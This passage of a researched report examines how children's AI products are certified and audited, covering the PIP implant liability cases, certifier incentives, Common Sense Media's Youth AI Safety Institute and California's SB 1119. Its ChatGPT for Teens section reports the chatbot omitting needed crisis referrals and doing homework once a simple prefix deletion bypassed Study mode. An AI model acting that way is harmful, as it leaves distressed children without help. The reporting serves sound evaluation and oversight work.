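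Courts have disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland owes the women. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that, under European law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left national law to determine whether a notified body was liable to patients. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2020 that the certifier had no contractual liability to patients but could be liable outside contract, as MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) reports.

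In France, the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling in 2018 and ordered a retrial in Paris (Le Quotidien du Médecin). In a separate case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability in February 2021 and admitted claims from 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. It also overturned the order to compensate for harm going back to April 2001, before the fraud had begun, and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. But criminal courts have treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud.

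Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555. At that average, the 13,456 claims admitted in Aix would cost about €223 million, which gives an idea of how large L can be.

The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland had been careless, but did not find that it passed PIP to keep its fees. The case is therefore weak evidence that payment corrupts certifiers. It does show that, even with a huge L, a certifier's staff may skip a check that would have cost almost nothing, such as a call to Nusil, if they see no reason to suspect their client.

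An AI certifier could make the equivalent check by examining invoices. Many makers of AI tutors rent the underlying model from another company, which bills them for its use. If a tutor was certified with one model but its maker was paying for a cheaper one, the certifier would probably spot the switch in the invoices before any conversation test revealed it.

### Whether competition makes certifiers better

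A company paying for certification may prefer an easy pass to a rigorous audit, so competition among auditors may not improve quality as it usually does when customers choose the better product. Credit ratings are a well-studied example. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade.

Between 2005 and 2007, the agency Standard & Poor's gave its top grade to complex bundles of debt. By mid-2009, it had downgraded 80% of them to below investment grade, the minimum many cautious investors require. Duflo and colleagues cite this International Monetary Fund finding in a 2012 draft of the Gujarat paper. The financial crisis explains some of the downgrades, so the figure doesn't prove bias.

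Two studies they summarise come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both results match what the F, p and L model predicts.

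Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Bolton and others showing that competition between rating agencies can encourage borrowers to shop for a good rating. Gujarat's audit market fits this pattern. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than an honest audit would. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting, much as owners of good cars withdraw from the market in Akerlof's model.

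A monopoly would not necessarily do better. Duflo and colleagues accept that certifiers in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but cite recent American history as evidence that this is not enough without oversight. Competition could help if certifiers were competing for the approval of someone who wanted accurate verdicts. For example, a scheme owner could give more work to the assessors who caught the most faults in its dummy products.

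### The case for letting suppliers pay

Supplier-paid certification has a reasonable defence. A certificate from a body known to pass everything is worthless, so a certifier has reason to protect its reputation, and good suppliers have reason to choose a strict one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where a reputation for accuracy could earn an auditor a higher price. Accreditation bodies also supervise certifiers and can suspend their accreditations, as UKAS did with all of the BBA's.

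Suppliers can hire a certifier as soon as a product is ready instead of joining a public queue, which matters for software that changes every few weeks. The companies that profit from the mark pay for it, and the public pays nothing directly. The contract can also give the certifier access to logs and internal systems that an outsider would never see.

The argument from reputation is the weakest of these for children's AI, because parents may never find out which certificates were wrong. Many AI certifiers are also too new to have much reputation to lose. Accreditation is only as useful as the accreditor's own checks, and Gujarat's regulator had similar powers but hardly used them.

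The arguments about public cost and access, however, justify only making suppliers pay, not letting them choose the assessor. A supplier could pay into a common fund and sign the same access agreement with an assessor someone else picked. Assignment might take a few days longer, but the short delay is worth accepting to remove the assessor's main reason to be lenient.

### The alternatives compared

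Extending the invented example shows how much each reform might do. Suppose £60,000 of the certifier's £100,000 comes from five years of audits and £40,000 from consulting for the same client. As before, p is 5% and L is £1,000,000 unless a reform changes them.

| Reform | F | p | L | Average gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | 5% | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
| Ban on consulting for the client | £60,000 | 5% | £1,000,000 | £10,000 |
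| New auditor after two years | £64,000 | 5% | £1,000,000 | £14,000 |
| Both of these rules together | £24,000 | 5% | £1,000,000 | −£26,000 |
| Assignment by lot, with a fixed fee | £40,000 | 5% | £1,000,000 | −£10,000 |
| Public reports | £100,000 | 8% | £1,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Stronger legal liability | £100,000 | 5% | £2,000,000 | £0 |
| Repeat checks on 20% of audits, catching 80% of false passes | £100,000 | 20.2% | £1,000,000 | −£102,000 |

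Repeat checks work best here, but only if the scheme owner expels certifiers it catches giving false passes. If disagreements over grading meant the checks caught only 30% of false passes, p would be about 10.7% and leniency would only just be unprofitable. This work could be done by the non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

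**Assignment by lot** removes audit fees from F because an assessor's verdict can't win or lose the client. Only assessors with the right skills can be in the draw, so a small market may offer just two or three. The system also needs funding that the client doesn't control, such as an industry-wide levy. Suppose England's scheme needs 9,000 assessor days a year at £800 each, plus a fifth more for repeat checks. That comes to £8.64 million, or a little under £1 for each of England's roughly nine million pupils. If suppliers paid in proportion to their sales, a small company would no longer face the same bill as a large one.

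Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the audited company: levies, funds run by a regulator, and payments by insurers or business customers. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But they recommend no single model, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies. An insurer would also care mainly about harms that lead to claims, which rarely include a child's slow loss of interest in friends.

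Rotating auditors limits the fees that a lenient auditor can expect from a client, and a successor may discover what the last auditor missed. But if the client picks the successor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Frequent rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new auditor has to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where that learning is expensive.

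**A ban on consulting** matters most when advice earns more than auditing. ISO/IEC 42006 already forbids certifiers of AI management systems from advising their certification clients on the same subjects. The 2025 roadmap from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presents outside assurance firms as both independent verifiers and providers of bespoke services to companies that lack expertise. A firm should not do both for the same product. But a ban may lead good firms to choose the more profitable consulting over auditing, as some did in Gujarat.

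Public reports let researchers and journalists repeat a test and compare the results. A report should give the version tested, the number of conversations and the failures in each risk area, while the scheme keeps some test questions secret. It should also list failed and abandoned assessments, so that a supplier can't move to an easier certifier unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues say that almost all outside evaluations of AI systems are now done under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. They want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. California has enacted independence rules for chatbot auditors.

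Fees are only one source of pressure on assessors. AI developers also decide who gets early or privileged access to their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their findings to keep that access. Donations can create similar pressure at Common Sense Media, which AI companies help fund. A levy would not solve the access problem unless the scheme's rules also guaranteed every assessor the same access.

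**Certifier liability** raises L, but the loss may come too late to influence anyone. More than 16 years passed between TÜV Rheinland's audit in November 2004 and the appeal court's ruling in Aix. At 5% interest, £1,000,000 payable in 16 years is worth about £458,000 today, which raises the break-even p from 10% to about 22%. The employee who signed the certificate may have retired by then. Heavy liability could also lead certifiers to narrow their certificates until the certificates cover almost nothing. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that a small certifier could pay, and would give the insurer a reason to check the certifier's work.

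Families would also have to prove which product the child used. The court in Aix rejected 6,205 claimants because their documents did not show that they had the implant model TÜV Rheinland had certified. A chatbot can change overnight and leave the user with no record of which version they used. Liability would therefore be of little use to families unless the scheme required makers to record which version each child used and keep those records for years.

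## Ratings that no company applies for: Common Sense Media

Some raters are not hired by any company, so they can publish a bad grade without losing a client. They choose a product, buy it or sign up as any customer would, test it, and publish the grade. The best-known rater of this kind for children's AI is Common Sense Media, an American charity founded in 2003 that many parents use to check whether a film or game suits their child's age.

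A rater that doesn't wait for applications can also grade companies that would never volunteer for certification. But it has no contract that lets it see a company's logs or the rules that trigger the company's alerts. It also has no clients to charge, so it needs another source of income. Common Sense Media gets some of its income from companies whose products it grades.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

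Common Sense Media has assessed AI products since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it moved this work into a new Youth AI Safety Institute. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the institute has an annual budget of $20 million. The launch announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026) named several leaders but gave no headcount. Robbie Torney runs standards and evaluations, and Geoffrey Fowler, a former newspaper technology columnist, runs public engagement. The first executive director, Tom Siegel, joined in September. He founded Google's trust and safety team and later co-founded a company that sells safety tools to online platforms, according to *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (Claims Journal, 2026).

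Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, chairs the board of advisers, which includes two paediatricians and a former head of AI at Apple. Advisers may not currently work for or be affiliated with a funder or partner organisation.

The Institute also writes standards and plans to publish open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. It is working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on the methods. Torney says that the Institute mainly decides what needs measuring and that the Center helps researchers agree on how to measure it.

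The Youth AI Safety Institute grades a product by rating each harm its testers document on how serious the consequences would be and how likely the harm is. Each combination of the two ratings corresponds to one of five risk levels.

| How likely the harm is | Negligible harm | Limited harm | Considerable harm | Significant harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |
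| Infrequent or occasional | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Probable or expected | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

A severe harm therefore rates at least High, however rare it is. The number of users also matters, because a failure rate that the Institute might tolerate in a niche product could hurt many children in a popular one. Counting users is a sensible way to decide which company to press first, but it is less helpful to a parent, since the danger to one child doesn't depend on how many others use the app. The Institute describes its grades as expert judgement, not a formula, so another careful team could reach a different grade from the same table.

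The company sees the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but can't edit or block the result.

### One assessment from start to finish

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky responded for the Institute in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They asked how easily a pupil could get around the new homework reminders, how quickly alerts would reach parents, and whether a warm, customisable voice would undermine OpenAI's promise not to encourage emotional dependence. The Institute published these questions before testing the new version, which made it harder to switch to different ones after seeing the results.

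According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran about half of the 4,000 prompts before the launch and half between 25 August and 28 September. Most accounts were registered to users aged 13 to 17. The accounts were a mix of free and paid, and only some were linked to a parent's account. Testers generally kept the default settings and covered homework, friendship, role play and mental health. A sister organisation reviewed OpenAI's privacy policies.

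The homework features were easy to get around. After the launch, when Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, was off, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% before. Parents could set Study Hours, but a teenager could leave Study mode by deleting a short prefix from a message.

The mental health tests influenced the grade most. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific health professional or a general medical service. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201.

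| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Before the launch, ChatGPT was already missing nearly a quarter of the necessary referrals. The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. Hotline referrals fell by about 20 replies, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in 40. The new teen settings may not have caused that fall, though, because OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between rounds.

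ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting. The Institute's clinicians judged much of its advice sound, and in places better than before the launch. But when a reply needed to include a crisis resource, ChatGPT provided one only 88% of the time for suicide and self-harm and 83% for eating disorders, below the Institute's 95% threshold. It also fell short on psychosis and mania. Because of these failures, ChatGPT received a grade of Unacceptable for keeping children safe.

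The Youth AI Safety Institute graded ChatGPT against eight principles. Two grades were Unacceptable, four were High and two were Moderate. The overall grade was Unacceptable because the Institute doesn't average the grades, which would have given a High.

That result depends on what counts as a crisis resource. If the Institute had counted advice to talk to a trusted adult, ChatGPT would have scored at least 94% across the 201 prompts, close to the threshold. The Institute has good reason not to count it, since one of its invented teenagers lives with an abusive father. Still, parents who see the word "Unacceptable" are unlikely to realise how much the rating depends on this definition.

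### What OpenAI disputes

OpenAI says the tests do not show how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) sets out OpenAI's specific objections, some of which are stronger than others.

The first concerns the accounts on which testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders without triggering an alert to a parent. OpenAI says many of these accounts had not finished linking to the parent's account, which takes several hours. The Institute found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not publish how many were in each group, which determines how much the lack of alerts shows. If six accounts were fully linked, it would rule out, with 95% confidence, an alert rate above about 39% for such conversations. If only two were, it would rule out only a rate above about 78%. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help pages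 only after reviewing the draft assessment, so a parent could previously have made the same mistake as the testers.

OpenAI's objection about age prediction is stronger. The company says its software can take up to two weeks to decide that an account registered to an adult belongs to a child. The testers ran about 1,000 prompts on such accounts over seven days, so they may have stopped before the software could decide. They still showed that a child can spend a week on the adult version. OpenAI says it provides some extra protection during the wait, but the testers saw no sign of it.

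OpenAI also says its own larger dataset shows that ChatGPT displayed hotline details to under-18s more often during the test period. This could be true even if ChatGPT also omitted them more often when they were needed. The testers saw a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the clinical experts thought none was necessary. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often ChatGPT gives a hotline in conversations that need one.

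The safety grade would stand even if OpenAI is right about the alerts and the age prediction, because the grade depends on the missed referrals. But the Institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed with one another, so nobody can tell how many of the 201 verdicts another team would have reversed.

### The grades so far

The main dated assessments from the Youth AI Safety Institute and its parent charity are these:

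| Product | Overall risk | Date | Is the maker or an affiliate a listed funder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI) | Unacceptable | 7 October 2026 | Yes |
| AI features in Google Search | Unacceptable | 14 July 2026 | No |
| AI mental health apps | Varies | 5 May 2026 | Several makers |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Moderate | 25 March 2026 | Yes |
| Grok (xAI) | Unacceptable | 22 January 2026 | No |
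| Chatbots used for mental health support, including ChatGPT and Claude | Unacceptable | 14 November 2025 | Some |

Common Sense Media's undated web page *Youth AI Safety Institute* rates AI products by risk. It rates Meta AI and AI toys Unacceptable, Google's Gemini High (both the under-13 version and the one with teen protections), and AI assistants for teachers Moderate.

ChatGPT's grade has fallen twice. It was Moderate risk in 2025, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. By that October it was High risk, even though Common Sense Media acknowledged that OpenAI had added parental controls. The lower grades don't necessarily mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because the Institute added tests for severe harms and long crisis conversations, and merged its general assessment with the one on mental health, where ChatGPT already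 had the lowest grade. It warns against treating the difference between the last two assessments as a direct measure of how the product changed.

The new tests also make it unfair to compare ChatGPT's October grade with Claude's March grade. A parent who sees "Moderate" beside one chatbot and "Unacceptable" beside another will probably assume both went through the same tests.

A company that fixes a fault cannot count on a better grade soon, whereas a certified supplier could at least pay for a retest. *Google Gemini rated high risk for kids and teens* reports that Google said it had added safeguards after some of Gemini's replies failed. The Institute notes any changes a company makes before publication, but its published method sets no timetable for retesting afterwards.

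### Can companies fund their own critic?

The Institute's listed funders include Anthropic, the image-sharing company Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The others are mostly investors and family foundations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the Institute tests. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Institute's budget comes from each funder.

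A rater that depends on corporate money might soften a grade, delay an assessment or quietly leave a funder's weakest product untested. Hendrix, who edits the website Tech Policy Press, raised the concern about corporate funding with Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI. Hendrix said that industry also takes part in governments' AI safety institutes, but that those bodies typically rely less on corporate money.

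The charity's links with OpenAI are also older than the Institute. In January 2024 the two announced that they would write AI guidelines and educational materials together. They also planned a set of "family-friendly" chatbots, based on Common Sense Media's ratings, for OpenAI's store, according to Kelly's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*. They later jointly backed a California ballot measure on children's AI safety.

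Reed answers that the money comes from a mix of philanthropy and companies, that funders have no say over tests or publication, and that the charity has spent 20 years annoying the companies it rates. Harsh grades for Grok or Meta AI do little to support the claim of independence, because neither product's maker is a listed funder. ChatGPT's grade is much better evidence, because the Institute gave ChatGPT its worst grade and told OpenAI to keep teenagers off it five months after naming the OpenAI Foundation as a funder.

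But a funder can also gain when its rivals are rated harshly. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and its chatbot has the mildest grade of the four. Common Sense Media also has a reason to be harsh, because it campaigns for stricter laws and alarming grades help its case. Reed says the Institute will produce only evidence and ratings, not advocacy, but its demand that OpenAI stop marketing a product comes close to advocacy.

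Common Sense Media has graded far too few companies to show whether funding affects its grades by comparing funders with non-funders. It has graded chatbots from at least seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Perplexity and Character.AI. Two of them are funders or have an affiliate that is one. If funding made no difference, there would still be a two-in-seven (29%) chance that one of those two got the mildest grade. Claude may also behave better than the other chatbots. Liao and colleagues simulated suicidal crises and found that conversations with five or more harmful flags were rarer for Claude Sonnet 5 than for GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

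Even with more grades, researchers could not soon tell whether Common Sense Media favours its funders. Suppose 60% of non-funders' products receive the lowest grade, and favouritism cuts that share to 40% for funders' products. A researcher would need nearly 100 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Pinterest do not make that many chatbots.

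Conversations are a better unit because the Institute has thousands of them. It could take a few hundred transcripts from funders' products and as many from other companies' products, remove the company names, and have outside clinicians grade them. If the Institute had consistently graded funders' products more leniently than the clinicians did, that would support the critics. This comparison would not show whether the Institute had avoided testing certain products, so it should also publish in advance which products it will assess and why.

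### Is it like crash-testing a car?

The Institute models its work on the ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that is funded by car insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, says that half a century of these ratings has pushed carmakers to build safer vehicles, and notes that America's traffic death rate last year was its second lowest ever. That figure is weak evidence, since road deaths also depend on seat belts, drink-driving and hospitals. The IIHS's regular consumer ratings date only from 1995.

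Reed's other examples have more striking numbers. Deaths from children's clothing catching fire fell from about one a week to two a year after a federal agency began testing pyjamas. Hairdryer electrocutions fell from 13 a year to one in seven years after the testing company UL toughened its standard. But the law required makers to meet the pyjama rules, and hairdryer makers had to meet UL's standard to carry its mark. Both cases therefore support compulsory rules or certification more than unsolicited ratings.

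The evidence for the car ratings is better. The IIHS compared its grades with real accidents and found that drivers of cars rated Good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated Poor. Few cars earned a Good rating when that test began, and nearly all do now. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, as technology advanced and governments tightened their rules.

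A later test provides clearer evidence that ratings change design. In 2012 the IIHS began crashing cars at the front corner on the driver's side, and makers strengthened their cars to pass. But when it ran the test on the passenger's side in 2016, using seven small SUVs with Good driver's-side ratings, only one did well enough for a Good rating. Makers had improved the side the IIHS rated, and passengers benefited less until it began rating their side too.

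Carmakers could respond so precisely because the IIHS fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummy, which lets them run the same crash in their own laboratories and predict the grade. Google, by contrast, said it could not review the prompts that Common Sense Media had used on Gemini. The Institute's planned open-source AI tests would give engineers specific problems to fix, but companies could then neglect whatever the tests leave out, as carmakers did with the passenger's side.

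The Institute also has no equivalent of the 46% figure. To get one, researchers would have to show that children who use a Moderate chatbot come to less harm than similar children who use an Unacceptable one.

The IIHS is also funded differently. Its backers are insurers, who pay claims when people are hurt in cars, so they save money if its ratings are accurate and carmakers respond to them. An AI company that funds the Institute may want safer products, but it also gains customers from a favorable grade.

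## Audits required by law: California's chatbot act

Outside raters can embarrass OpenAI, but they can't make it open its records. California's Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), named Adam's Law, requires large companies that offer companion chatbots to children to hire an independent auditor and hand over the documents the auditor needs. Companion chatbots are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, and the first audits are due by 1 January 2029. The law creates no safety mark, and the public will see only a summary of each audit.

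### How the audit got into law

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. Early versions of the bill also required an outside audit. According to the trade group TechNet, legislators removed the requirement after companies objected to the burden and to disclosing confidential information. TechNet's letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

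Common Sense Media sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, which went to Newsom the same year. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Because a chatbot writes each reply anew, few makers could have promised to meet that standard. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023* (2026), he warned that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots, and promised to work on a replacement.

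Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI tried to bypass the legislature by putting their own rules to voters in a ballot measure. The measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and origin in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The charity Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. Business groups also disliked the use of a ballot measure, and the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) argued that such proposals would have limited the legislature's role. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign.

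SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, and AB 2023, by Assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then built on the measure's framework, including its audits. The two bills were nearly identical. SB 1119 passed the Assembly 64 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 0. It is known as Adam's Law, in memory of a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats the law as a sign that OpenAI has changed its approach to state regulation.

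### Which companies need an audit, and when

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), differs a good deal from earlier drafts. The law applies to a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if its maker doesn't sell it as a companion. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt. A company can also avoid the audit by determining its users' ages and excluding children. It then only has to publish a description of its age checks.

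Until 2032, a company needs no audit if its gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million, though it still has to follow the safety rules. More than 100 companion chatbot apps are in use worldwide, according to an estimate cited in a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature, and many are probably too small to need an audit. The exemption spares start-ups a heavy cost, but revenue is a poor measure of the danger to each child. An app with $30 million in revenue and 300,000 lonely teenage users could go unaudited for three years after the larger companies' deadline.

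A chatbot already on the market needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one that launches later needs an audit before launch. After that, the company must commission an audit every two years. It also needs one before releasing an update that materially changes the chatbot, but only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

That condition depends largely on the company's own judgment. If it expected an update to make children safer, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Teens, and recorded that in its risk assessment, it would not need an extra audit. The next regular audit could be almost two years away.

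### Who counts as an independent auditor

An early draft of SB 1119 required an auditor certified by the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer. By May 2026 the bill instead required the Attorney General to write rules on auditors' eligibility and independence by 1 January 2028. Amendments in August removed that requirement. The Attorney General now only has to set up a way for consumers to report problems with chatbots, also by 1 January 2028.

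The enacted law, SB 1119, contains two versions of the audit section. The first requires an external auditor, and neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The first version applies only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, is not in effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, a day before SB 1119, and should take effect on time. If it does, the second version will apply, which omits all of these safeguards because AB 1405 has its own.

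According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts this kind of audit must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. Auditors must pay a fee and submit their contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words and a written account of their procedures. They don't have to take an exam, and no official has to watch them work before they register. UKAS, by contrast, watches certifiers work before accrediting them. The registry must display a notice that registration is not a state endorsement.

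Registered auditors may not have any interest or relationship likely to impair their judgement, although a reasonable fee does not count as one. They may not audit their own work. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit, and nobody working on the audit may seek a job there while it is under way. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them apply once the audit is over.

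AB 1405 doesn't repeat the explicit ban on fees that depend on the result, though such a fee would presumably count as a forbidden interest. It also replaces the perjury clause with a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's requirements. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has the usual incentive to be lenient.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's codes. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that AI assurance was already part of its members' work. Accountants know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, and they can lose their licences, but they may know very little about how a distressed 13-year-old writes.

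AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, and the agency does not have to open the registry until 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. An auditor who does the work in 2028 may therefore be bound only by SB 1119's general requirement to be an "independent third-party auditor". The agency could largely fix this by opening the registry early. A third new law, SB 813, may also help, because it sets up a framework for independent AI audits, according to KION.

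### An audit of controls rather than conversations

The safety duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also have parental controls and a protocol for suicidal users. Notifications and, in most cases, long-term memory must be off by default on a child's account, and only a parent can change these settings. The defaults also limit a child to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. England's standards for school AI do not specify figures for such limits.

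The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

The audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that a company needs in order to comply with these duties. The company must give the auditor all the documentation reasonably necessary, but it can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the company has set up suitable policies and followed them.

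The report has to cover:

- the company's policies for meeting each requirement
- its measures against risks to children, with documentation of the tests of whether they work
- any material departures from the law, with an explanation
- its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority

AB 1405 also requires the audit's results, suggested remedies for any faults, and the audit's limitations. The auditor must list anything in scope that was not assessed and any important missing evidence. This is valuable because a reader could otherwise assume that an untested risk had been ruled out.

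The required audit resembles management-system certification more than a product test. The law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot or read children's chat logs, and it sets no maximum failure rate.

Suppose a company sends its chatbot 1,000 simulated messages from children in crisis, and the chatbot provides a hotline or another referral in 850 cases. The company records the result, an executive reviews it, and a team starts work on improvements. An auditor could truthfully report that the crisis protocol exists, that the company tested it and that the responsible people did their jobs. But if children send 200,000 such messages a year and the chatbot fails at the same rate, 30,000 of them will get no referral.

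Under the law, a strict auditor could object that a measure that fails 15% of the time isn't reasonable, and could run further tests. But a less diligent auditor could check only the company's procedures, as TÜV Rheinland did at the implant maker PIP.

The bill's successive digests, collected by CalMatters (2026), show that one August version obliged companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of serious harm to a minor, and that the next version dropped this. Going by the amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the duty lasted from 17 to 28 August. It would have been more difficult to audit on paper, because an auditor could hardly have judged compliance without looking at what the chatbot told children.

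Auditing controls still has advantages. Two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a company follows its crisis protocol than on whether its chatbot flatters children too much. Sound procedures can also remain in place after an update makes test results obsolete. But sound procedures don't guarantee working safeguards, as the EDDS Institute found with school software.

### Who gets to read the report

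The auditor gives the full report to the company, which must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. Within 30 business days, the company sends the Attorney General a summary of the findings on the required subjects. A responsible officer confirms that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the company must also post a "high-level summary" of the results on its website.

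The company is responsible for both summaries, and the law sets few requirements for the content of the public one. If an auditor found 12 faults, the company might write that the audit "identified opportunities to strengthen our protections". A parent could not tell from this whether the faults concerned a badly placed menu or missed suicide warnings.

The Attorney General can request the full report, but only "for cause". The company then has 30 business days to provide it and may redact trade secrets and private information if it gives its reasons. The Attorney General may use the report to enforce the law but must otherwise keep it confidential. But some of the best evidence of cause may be in the report itself. Until the Attorney General has it, the office must rely on the company's summary, consumers' complaints, lawsuits and outside tests such as Common Sense Media's.

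The June versions of both bills would have sent every full audit report to the Attorney General. The full reports would have been confidential, but researchers could have studied anonymised audit data, and the Attorney General would have published an annual report with a summary of each audit, compliance rates and common failings. The August amendments removed the annual report and kept the full reports confidential. After the final vote, Padilla's press release on the California Senate website said that auditors' findings would go to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General will receive only a summary unless there is cause to ask for more.

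Some confidentiality is justified. A full report might reveal which phrases get past a self-harm filter, or describe conversations with real children. The Chamber of Commerce also warned that companies would write less candid risk assessments if opponents could use them in court. But a company could publish its test results and the list of risks nobody examined without giving away how its filters work.

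Public prosecutors can seek penalties from a company of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure of a crisis protocol that affected 1,000 children could lead to penalties of up to $5 million. Families can sue over actual harm from breaches of the main safety duties, but not over a missing or careless audit, so only prosecutors can enforce the audit requirement under this law.

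### What supporters and opponents wanted

The Los Angeles school district supported outside audits as a way to check that "the guardrails are enforced and working as intended". The audit in the enacted law is better suited to checking that guardrails exist and that staff maintain them than to checking that the guardrails work.

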